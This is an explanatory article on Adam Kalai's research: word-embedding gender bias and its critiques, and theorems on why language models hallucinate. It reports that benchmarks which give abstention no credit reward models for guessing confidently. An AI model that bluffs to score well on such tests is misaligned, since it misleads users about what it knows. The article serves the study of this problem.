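# Adam Tauman Kalai on why language models hallucinate and on bias in word embeddings

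## Who is Adam Tauman Kalai, and what has he worked on?

Adam Tauman Kalai is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning theory and AI safety. In 2016 he and four colleagues found gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the tables of numbers that much software of the time used to represent the meanings of words. Since 2023 he and several co-authors have been trying to explain why language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state falsehoods so fluently, and why the tests that developers rely on reward them for guessing. Kalai did this work at Microsoft Research and then at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2026 he left OpenAI and co-founded a nonprofit institute for AI safety.

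### Career

Kalai studied at Harvard as an undergraduate, then took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Avrim Blum. His thesis, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Kalai, 2001), covers three problems that look unrelated: a strategy for investing in stocks, a common way of estimating how often a learned rule will err, and search trees that rearrange themselves with use. He treated each as a problem of combining the advice of many "experts". The investment strategy, for instance, earns exactly what a randomly chosen member of a large family of simpler strategies would earn on average, and this view let Kalai and Blum replace a hard analysis with a short one. His papers on hallucination, two decades later, also make probabilistic arguments about simplified settings.

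In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's thesis. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong, though each sounds like a thesis that somebody in his field might have written. Researchers call a plausible but false statement produced by a language model a hallucination.

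Santosh Vempala, a mathematician and computer scientist, sat on Kalai's thesis committee, supervised his postdoctoral work at MIT and later co-wrote all the hallucination papers with him. Kalai was an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago from 2003 to 2006, according to TTIC's *Research Assistant Professor Alumni*, and then at Georgia Tech. In 2008 he joined Microsoft Research New England, a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that opened that year. He stayed until 2023 and worked on fairness, game theory, crowdsourcing, code generation and computer humour, among other subjects. He also belongs to the science team of Project CETI, which is trying to translate the communication of whales.

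Kalai was a research scientist at OpenAI working on "AI Safety and Ethics", according to the biography for his June 2024 lecture, *When calibration goes awry*. In 2025 he, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir proposed combining the outputs of several generative models to make the result safer.

Kalai has since left OpenAI. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, says that he "left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute", but gives no other reason and no date. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI still listed him at OpenAI on a profile page, *Adam Kalai*, last updated in January 2026. Profile pages can be out of date, so this is weak evidence, but together with the institute's announcement in August it suggests that he moved in the first eight months of 2026. By 13 November, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* described him as a cofounder of RESI and a former OpenAI research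 scientist.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

Kalai founded RESI with two cryptographers, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. RESI is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and takes donations through a host charity, the Edward Charles Foundation.

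RESI studies superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, and its slogan is "safe by design". It wants designers to first write down the safety property they want, then build a mechanism whose guarantees they can analyse before anyone deploys the system, instead of building first and looking for problems afterwards. RESI calls testing, benchmarking and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) crucial for finding failures, but says that they "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent."

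The reason for that last claim is that a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, and testers run ten thousand random prompts. They have about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a hundred million people use the model, the failure will occur many times a day, and an attacker looking for it would choose prompts deliberately. More testing lowers the chance of missing a failure but doesn't eliminate it, whereas a proof can cover every input if its assumptions hold.

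RESI models this on the history of cryptography. Early cipher designers invented a scheme, watched others break it, and patched it. The modern field began when researchers defined precisely what "secure" should mean and then built schemes that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI also points to aviation, where engineers repeatedly flew and fixed aircraft until they could model phenomena such as turbulence well enough to design against them.

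It is unclear how far the comparison with cryptography carries over. Cryptographers could define exactly what it means for an attacker to win, for example by telling which of two messages an encrypted text contains. Harm has no comparably precise definition for an AI system that gives advice, writes code and acts in the world, and a proof based on the wrong definition would not protect anyone. RESI seems well aware of this. It lists rigorous definitions among the things it has yet to produce, counts impossibility results as progress, and describes its work as a bet. It presents that work as a complement to testing and other existing kinds of safety research. Its possible first topics include verification, incentives, cryptographic mechanisms and legal mechanisms, though it had not settled on them when it put up its site.

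### The main papers

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi, Kai-Wei Chang, James Zou, Venkatesh Saligrama and Kalai found that word embeddings contain gender stereotypes. They offered a method for removing these stereotypes while keeping legitimate associations, such as the one between "queen" and "female". All five were at Boston University or Microsoft Research New England.

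Kalai's first paper on hallucination dates from 2023 and was revised in March 2024. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well, in a particular statistical sense, will produce falsehoods about certain kinds of facts at some minimum rate, even if every statement in its training text is true. The title page gives Kalai's affiliation as OpenAI, but he did the work at Microsoft.

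Kalai and Vempala published *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025 with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI. They extended the earlier result to a much broader class of errors. They also argued that hallucinations survive the later stages of training because most tests give a model no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for being wrong.

In April 2026 the same four authors published *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* in *Nature*. According to Georgia Tech's summary, they propose a remedy called the "open rubric", a test question that states how the grader will score errors and expressions of uncertainty.

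### Words as vectors

Word embeddings help computers work with words by giving each one a list of numbers, called a vector. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly studied an embedding that covers three million English words and phrases, with 300 numbers for each. A program called word2vec computed those numbers from which words appear near each other in Google News articles.

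To measure closeness, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the inner product, which is found by multiplying each number in u by the corresponding number in v and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

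In an invented embedding with two numbers per word, suppose "cat" is (0.8, 0.6), "dog" is (0.6, 0.8) and "cow" is (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine between any two is their inner product. This is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for "cat" and "dog" and 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 for "cat" and "cow", so "cat" is more similar to "dog" than to "cow".

Researchers made the surprising discovery that differences between word vectors also carry meaning. In another invented example, the first number stands for royalty and the second for gender: "man" is (0, 1), "woman" is (0, −1), "king" is (1, 1) and "queen" is (1, −1). To solve "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program starts at "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman". The result is (1, −1), which is "queen". In a real embedding, individual numbers don't have such clear meanings and the result rarely matches a word exactly, so the program looks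 for a nearby word. The method still often works. For example, given "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?", it returns "Japan".

In the invented example, the words for men and women differ in the second number. Real embeddings have a similar gender direction, the line along which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ. But words with no gender in their definition also have a position along that line. The same arithmetic that finds "queen" completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." with "homemaker", which is where the 2016 paper got its title.

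### Language models and how developers train them

Whereas an embedding is a fixed table, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns every possible string of words a probability, high for ordinary sentences and tiny for gibberish. Most models do this by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). After "she ordered a tuna", a model might give "sandwich" a probability of 60% and "salad" 30%, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. Multiplying the next-word probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. To generate text, the program picks a next word according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence, and repeats.

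The same model can both predict text and write it, but Kalai and Vempala point out that these tasks have different standards. They make up a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews praised it. When a phone suggests words as its owner types, "sandwich" is a good prediction after "tuna". But a randomly composed sentence of this sort, stated as fact, is nearly always false, because the possible lunches far outnumber the ones people actually ate.

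Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the training program adjusts the model so that it assigns a high probability to a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions if lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. One widespread method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the training program shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Kalai and his colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had shown such methods reduce some false outputs, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

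### Calibration

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to events match how often those events occur. The standard illustration, from the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982, is a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and her other forecasts hold up in the same way.

Calibration is a weaker virtue than it sounds. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. A forecaster who only predicts 0% or 100% and is always right is calibrated too. Calibration guarantees that the stated probabilities are accurate measures of confidence, and pretraining tends to push a model towards it.

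Post-training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was better calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before post-training than after. It therefore matters whether a claim about hallucination concerns a model before or after post-training. Vempala told Georgia Tech in 2026 that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs [large language models] are calibrated to a limited dataset", but he and Kalai had warned in their first paper against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about calibrated base models and the second is about finished assistants, whose developers can give up some calibration to reduce falsehoods.

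### Benchmarks and abstention

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and public leaderboards rank models by their scores. Many benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

"Anything else" includes abstention, which means giving an answer such as "I don't know" instead of guessing. A model could in principle avoid all hallucinations by answering "I don't know" to every question, but few people would use it. The practical aim is a model that abstains when it is unlikely to be right.

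Kalai's birthday is a good test of this because no rule can predict it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly available model at the time, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. On a benchmark with binary grading, each of those answers would have scored 0, the same as "I don't know", while a date picked at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring 1.

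## How did the 2016 paper find gender bias in word embeddings, and did its remedy work?

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that lie closer to "she" than to "he", or the reverse. The people they asked said that many of the results matched common stereotypes. Their remedy fully removes each neutral word's lean towards one gender, but later researchers showed that a program can still recover much of the stereotyping from the rest of the word's vector.

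### Finding the stereotypes

Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases in the Google News embedding, discarded any that were long or contained capital letters, digits or punctuation, and kept the remaining 26,377. They scaled each vector to length 1.

The researchers subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction, then took the inner product of each occupation's vector with that direction to measure how far the occupation leaned towards either word. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" leaned furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" towards "he". The researchers then paid American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate occupations as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, with ten workers rating each one. The correlation between the embedding's ranking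 and the workers' was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The researchers call this strong, though "moderate" seems fairer.

Another embedding, which a different program called GloVe had computed from web pages, put the occupations in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81. So the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of word2vec or of news writing.

The researchers also looked at analogies. The usual analogy puzzle supplies three words and asks for a fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only "she" and "he", and had a program search for other pairs of words, x and y, that differ in the same way. It scored each pair like this:

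S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x points the same way as the step from "he" to "she". The distance limit keeps the two words related, since vectors of length 1 that are at most 1 apart form an angle of at most 60 degrees. Without a limit, the best female partner for almost any word would be "her", because "her" is so feminine.

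Ten workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. They rated 72 as appropriate analogies, such as "queen–king", and 29 as stereotypes, such as "sewing–carpentry" and "nurse–surgeon". Bolukbasi and colleagues say that a pair counted as a stereotype if at least five workers called it one, but in the ratings in their appendix, 38 pairs meet that threshold and 29 meet a threshold of six. The instructions used doctors and nurses as an example of a stereotype, which may have influenced the ratings of similar pairs.

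### The gender direction and direct bias

The difference between the vectors for any single pair of words, such as "she" and "he", is a slightly unreliable guide to gender. "Man", for instance, is also a verb ("man the station") and an exclamation, and its vector reflects those uses too. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore computed the differences within ten pairs, including "woman–man", "daughter–son" and "Mary–John", and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which they varied most. This direction, the gender direction g, accounted for most of the variation, far more than the top direction does for ten random vectors.

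They used it to define the direct bias of an embedding. If N is the set of words that ought to be neutral, and |N| is how many there are, then

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summing over every word w in N

The absolute value stops words that lean towards "she" from cancelling out words that lean towards "he". The number c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the formula gives the average size of the lean, and with c = 0, any lean, however small, counts as 1.

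For 327 occupation words, with c = 1, the direct bias was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupation words lean substantially toward one gender. But a random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with g, so the average lean was less than twice what chance would produce. Which words lean toward which gender is stronger evidence of bias than the size of the average.

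Bias can also affect how close two gender-neutral words are. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because both words are associated with women. To measure this indirect bias, the researchers removed the gender direction from both vectors, rescaled them, and calculated what share of the original similarity had disappeared. The share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", and about zero for "pitcher" and "softball", which are connected through the sport.

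### Hard and soft debiasing

Some words, such as "queen", are gendered by definition, so the remedy needs a list of words to leave alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for terms such as "female" and "husband" and picked 218 gender-specific words by hand. They then trained a classifier on these to find more, which expanded the list to 6,449 of the three million words in the embedding. They treated all other words as neutral, including words for clothing.

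Hard debiasing has two steps. The neutralise step removes a neutral word's component along the gender direction and restores the vector to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, the first for medical work and the second for gender. Then g is (0, 1), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, −1). If "nurse" is (0.8, −0.6), its cosine is 0.6 with "woman" and −0.6 with "man", and its inner product with g is −0.6. Subtracting −0.6 × (0, 1) leaves (0.8, 0), and dividing by the length, 0.8, gives (1, 0). "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0 with both words.

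The equalise step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender. It replaces the parts of the two vectors outside the gender direction with their average, then places the words at equal distances on either side of neutral. Suppose "grandmother" is (0.8, −0.6) and "grandfather" is (0.6, 0.8), where the second number is the gender component, and "babysit" is (1, 0) after neutralising. "Babysit" is closer to "grandmother", with a cosine of 0.8 against 0.6. Equalising moves the grandparents to about (0.7, −0.71) and (0.7, 0.71), so "babysit" has a cosine of 0.7 with each. The step also removes some useful distinctions from the embedding, such as the fact that "grandfather" but not "grandmother" is used as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

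Soft debiasing is a compromise. It looks for a single linear transformation T, applied to every vector, that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

Here W holds all the word vectors and N only the neutral ones. The left-hand term grows when similarities between words change, and the right-hand term grows when neutral words have larger components along the gender direction. A large λ gives the same result as neutralising. The researchers used λ = 0.2 and found soft debiasing less effective at removing bias.

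After hard debiasing, workers judged 6% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotypes, down from 19%. For "he is to doctor as she is to...", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". The embedding also did about as well as before on three standard benchmarks, two that test whether related words have similar vectors (RG and WS) and one that tests analogies (MSR):

| Benchmark | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
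|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| MSR | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

The benchmark scores are good evidence that debiasing does little damage. The fall from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence that the bias is gone, because the analogy test measures almost exactly what the algorithm removes. Once the algorithm has equalised "she" and "he", they differ only along the gender direction. Two neutralised words don't differ along that direction, so any pair of them scores zero and cannot reach the top of the list. All nine pairs that workers still called stereotypes, including "hostess–bartender" and "ballerina–dancer", contain a word that the researchers had chosen not to neutralise.

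### The bias that remains

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the rest of the embedding and noticed that hard debiasing barely changes how similar most words are to each other. Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the gender direction. That direction contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their similarity, so their cosine is still about 0.48 after neutralising. If "nurse" was near "receptionist" before debiasing, it will stay there.

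Gonen and Goldberg took the words that had been the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning before debiasing. They had a clustering program sort the debiased vectors into two groups, without telling it which words had leaned which way. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Guessing would give about 50%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words, and it predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before debiasing. They found similar results for an embedding whose creators had tried to confine gender to a single number in each vector during training.

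This undermines the claim in the 2016 abstract that applications can use the debiased embeddings "without amplifying gender bias". Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to screen résumés from a company's past decisions. If the company favoured men, the program could learn to mark down words that cluster with "receptionist", even if none of them is closer to "she" than to "he". The narrower claim that neutral words end up equally far from both words in each gendered pair still holds. So does the finding that the original embedding contains stereotypes, which Gonen and Goldberg accept and use as their basis for comparison.

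The 92.5% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. The words that leaned furthest towards "she" include "bra", "breastfeeding" and "watercolors", and those that leaned furthest towards "he" include "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery". A clustering program might well separate many of these by topic alone, and Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to preserve associations within topics such as football. But a résumé screener could discriminate by topic too, so this only partly defends the remedy.

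Bolukbasi and colleagues had also anticipated the issue, since they defined indirect bias themselves. They reported that after debiasing, the occupations nearest the "softball" end of the softball–football line were "pitcher", "infielder" and "major leaguer", and "receptionist" had moved down. They admitted that they had no ground truth for measuring indirect bias properly, and their one encouraging example is weak evidence compared with tests on thousands of words.

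### The missing answer in the analogies

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, objected to the analogies, including the one in the 2016 title. The standard search program never returns a word that appears in the question, so it cannot complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." with "computer programmer". When Nissim and colleagues lifted this restriction, they got that answer. "He is to doctor as she is to..." gave "nurse" with the restriction and "doctor" without it.

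"Homemaker" is therefore the runner-up, which makes the title much less damning than it sounds. Bolukbasi and colleagues disclosed the restriction and didn't invent it to make embeddings look sexist. Their appendix explains that the closest word is often the one in the question, which makes for a useless analogy. The famous successes depend on the same rule. Without it, "man is to king as woman is to..." gives "king", and Nissim and colleagues found that accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. The runner-up is also some evidence of stereotyping, because an embedding without stereotypes would more plausibly return another technical job than "homemaker".

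The 150 pairs that workers rated came from the pair-finding formula, which doesn't start from a fixed occupation. This formula also can't return "doctor–doctor", since a word minus itself is zero, but a more serious problem is that its output depends heavily on the settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to...", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a distance limit of 0.9, and "doctors" with a limit of 0.8. With the full vocabulary and the original limit, they got "gynecologist", a word just too rare to be among the 50,000 that Bolukbasi and colleagues started from. "Computer programmer" was also too rare to be included. The 19% figure is therefore specific to one set of choices.

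People who search for biased analogies can also find them too easily. Nissim and colleagues describe another team that accidentally ran a query about race backwards and still reported the result as evidence of the bias it expected.

None of this affects the occupation rankings or the direct-bias score, which don't use analogies. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases and need attention, but they think analogies are a poor way to show those biases.

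### Newer embeddings and chatbots

Today's language models recompute each word's vector based on the surrounding text, so most systems no longer rely mainly on a fixed table of word vectors. But developers still use embeddings, often of whole sentences, to search documents and match people with jobs. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) reports a bias test of two such models, a general one called MPNet and one called UWE that its developers had trained further on job data. Both showed statistically significant associations between gender and occupation, and on a test with engineering and creative-arts jobs the associations were stronger in UWE. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) still includes removing a direction as one of three ways to control bias in an embedding model that finds documents for a chatbot.

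Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) described a hypothetical harm in which a search engine ranks John's web page above Mary's when somebody looks for a computer science student. Kalai and nine co-authors later tested the effect of users' names in ChatGPT, which can remember a name between conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), they studied "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot rather than to someone being assessed with it, such as a job applicant.

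The researchers gave the chatbot the same request under different names, such as John and Amanda, and compared the responses. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, which let the researchers analyse millions of real chats without reading them. They covered six models, 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the quality of the answers didn't depend on the gender or race suggested by a name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to around 1% in some areas for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes, and users with female-sounding names more often got female protagonists, which some of those users may have liked.

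Eloundou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning during post-training significantly reduced these biases. This is encouraging for users, but the finding covers only what the chatbot writes. Gonen and Goldberg's results are a reason not to assume that the associations are also gone from the model's internal vectors.

The low rates also call for caution because OpenAI was testing its own product with its own model, GPT-4o, as the judge. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the low rate of racial stereotypes is less trustworthy. The study also covered only names, mostly in English, and people reveal their gender or background in many other ways. OpenAI made the test part of its standard evaluations, and its 2026 report on the safety of GPT-5.5 includes a section on first-person fairness.

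Hiring tests have also found gender bias in language models, but it favoured women, which the 2016 stereotypes would not suggest. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. When the tests included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% despite that instruction, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also found that most models chose women slightly more often for things like promotions and loans.

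Karvonen and Marks then tried a remedy much like neutralising. At each layer of a model, they compared the average internal vectors for two groups, such as men and women, to find a direction that separates them. While the model was assessing a candidate, they moved the model's vectors to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. Setting the component along that direction to zero, as in 2016, left some models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint adjustment cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

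Removing a direction likely worked much better here partly because nothing was trained on the edited vectors afterwards. Gonen and Goldberg trained a new classifier on the debiased embedding, and it could use whatever clues were left. Karvonen and Marks edited models that had already finished training, so those models could not learn a substitute for the missing information. If a company trained a new hiring program on the edited vectors, the bias could return.

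## Why would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

New text always contains some true statements that were missing from the training text, so a base model that predicts well has to give such statements some probability. For facts like birthdays, the model can't use the training text to distinguish the missing truths from the many falsehoods that look just like them, so much of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's 2023 theorem makes this idea precise, and the 2025 paper gets a broader result by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

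### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A program can use the rules of arithmetic to work out that 572 is less than 120,523, even if that pair of numbers never appeared in its training data, but it can't use a rule to work out what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, in an idealised setting where every training document is true, contains at most one fact, and comes from a source that never changes.

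Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often a new document from that source will contain a fact that the training data lacks, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents. If you remove a random document from the training data, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. A new document is in much the same position as the removed one, so this fraction, called the singleton rate, approximates the chance that it contains a new fact.

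Suppose ten training sentences state birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different person's. The singleton rate is 0.2 because two of the ten sentences state a birthday that appears only once, even though those two people are half of the four mentioned. The next sentence has roughly a 20% chance of stating a birthday that isn't in the training data.

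A calibrated model must therefore put at least roughly 20% of its probability on birthdays it has not seen. It can't concentrate that probability on the right dates, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of it goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

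Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration ranges from 0, for a calibrated model, to 1. The other two corrections are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The bound holds for any learning algorithm. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

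Collecting more text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many large collections a constant share of items appears exactly once, however big the collection gets.

Titles of academic papers are different, because authors advertise their work. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on the author's CV, a university page and several indexes. Few titles are singletons, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent them. Kalai and Vempala think other causes, such as limited capacity, may be responsible. The same probably goes for Kalai's thesis title, which three chatbots got wrong, since it presumably appears on more than one web page.

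The most questionable assumption is "regularity", which means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learned their habits would hallucinate less. Kalai and Vempala also proved a version of the result that allows some irregularity, but the bound gets weaker as facts become more predictable.

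### Judging is easier than writing

The 2023 theorem did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added both and extended the analysis beyond arbitrary facts. They compared a base model's error rate with its score on a yes-or-no test they call "Is-It-Valid".

Half of the statements in the test come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a response "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, and "error" otherwise. For any base model and any error-free training distribution,

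err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that the model's response to a prompt is an error.
- err_iiv is the probability that the rule mislabels a statement in the test.
- V_c is the set of valid responses to a prompt c, and max|V_c| is the size of the largest such set.
- E_c is the set of plausible but wrong responses to c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set.
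- δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of responses above the threshold, p̂(A) is how often the model produces one of them, and p(A) is how often the training distribution does.

To prove this for a single prompt with |V| valid responses and |E| errors, suppose the rule labels some error "valid". That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|. Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to err as it does to the error rate on the test.

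The rule may label some valid responses "error". Because valid responses make up half the test, these mislabeled responses are twice as large a share of real text as they are of the test. The total probability the model puts below the threshold must match their share of real text to within δ. Valid responses below the threshold can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

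### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is only interesting if δ is small. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over real text x. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probability of everything in A by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With natural logarithms, the loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) + ln(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(A)) − p(A)·ln s

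At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slightly different s would give a lower loss.

For example, if a model puts 70% of its probability above the threshold but only 50% of real text falls there, δ is 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by 3/7 and rescaling lowers the 70% to 50% and reduces the loss by about 0.09. A training program that can make adjustments this simple should make them.

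This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of 0. The argument concerns the loss on new text from the same source. A model that only memorised its training set could do very well on that set, but it would have infinite loss on any other sentence.

### Two calculations with birthdays

Suppose a model has learned how to write dates but doesn't know anyone's birthday. When asked for a birthday, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, which is slightly higher, so the rule labels every date "error". The rule is right about the random errors and wrong about the real birthdays, so err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing is above the threshold, so δ is 0. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 0.995. The model's true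 error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

Most models have learned some birthdays. For arbitrary facts in general, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and sr is the singleton rate, which excludes examples that answer "I don't know". With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 100 million examples, the corrections are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least about 0.18 − δ. With 1,000 examples, the correction for sample size alone is 2.4, so the bound is negative and useless. At this singleton rate, the bound becomes positive at roughly 330,000 examples.

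Kalai and colleagues also described a calibrated model that nearly matches the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data. For people whose answers do not appear there, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the case with 100 million training examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20, so a theorem of this kind could not be much stronger.

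These rates apply when users ask about people in the same proportions as those people appear in the training text. Users who mostly asked about obscure people would see more errors.

### Models that never make an error

Some models never state a falsehood, and the theorem has to be consistent with them. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) go through several in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT.

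If the training text always gives a date, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" mislabels every real birthday, so 2·err_iiv is 1. All of the model's output is above the threshold and none of the training text is, so δ is also 1. The bound is then just below zero, which is consistent with the model's error rate of zero.

Another model repeats random training examples. With a singleton rate of 0.2, about 20% of new text is missing from its training data. It mislabels that text as errors, so 2·err_iiv is about 0.2. The model gives above-threshold probability to all of its own output but only about 80% of new text, so δ is also about 0.2, and the two terms cancel. Horokh and Rizzo give a δ of 0 for this model, but they treat the training data as containing every valid statement, so no valid statement is unseen.

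A better design would answer from memory where it can and say "I don't know" otherwise. It would also make no errors and have a δ of about 0.2. It would be an excellent assistant but a poor predictor of text, because real authors do state the birthdays of people missing from its training data. So the theorem rules out only a model that is both truthful about arbitrary facts and well calibrated in this sense.

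### Other causes of errors

A model can also fail on questions that have a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The task is difficult partly because these models receive words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. This suggests that the facts were learnable and that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor model for the task.

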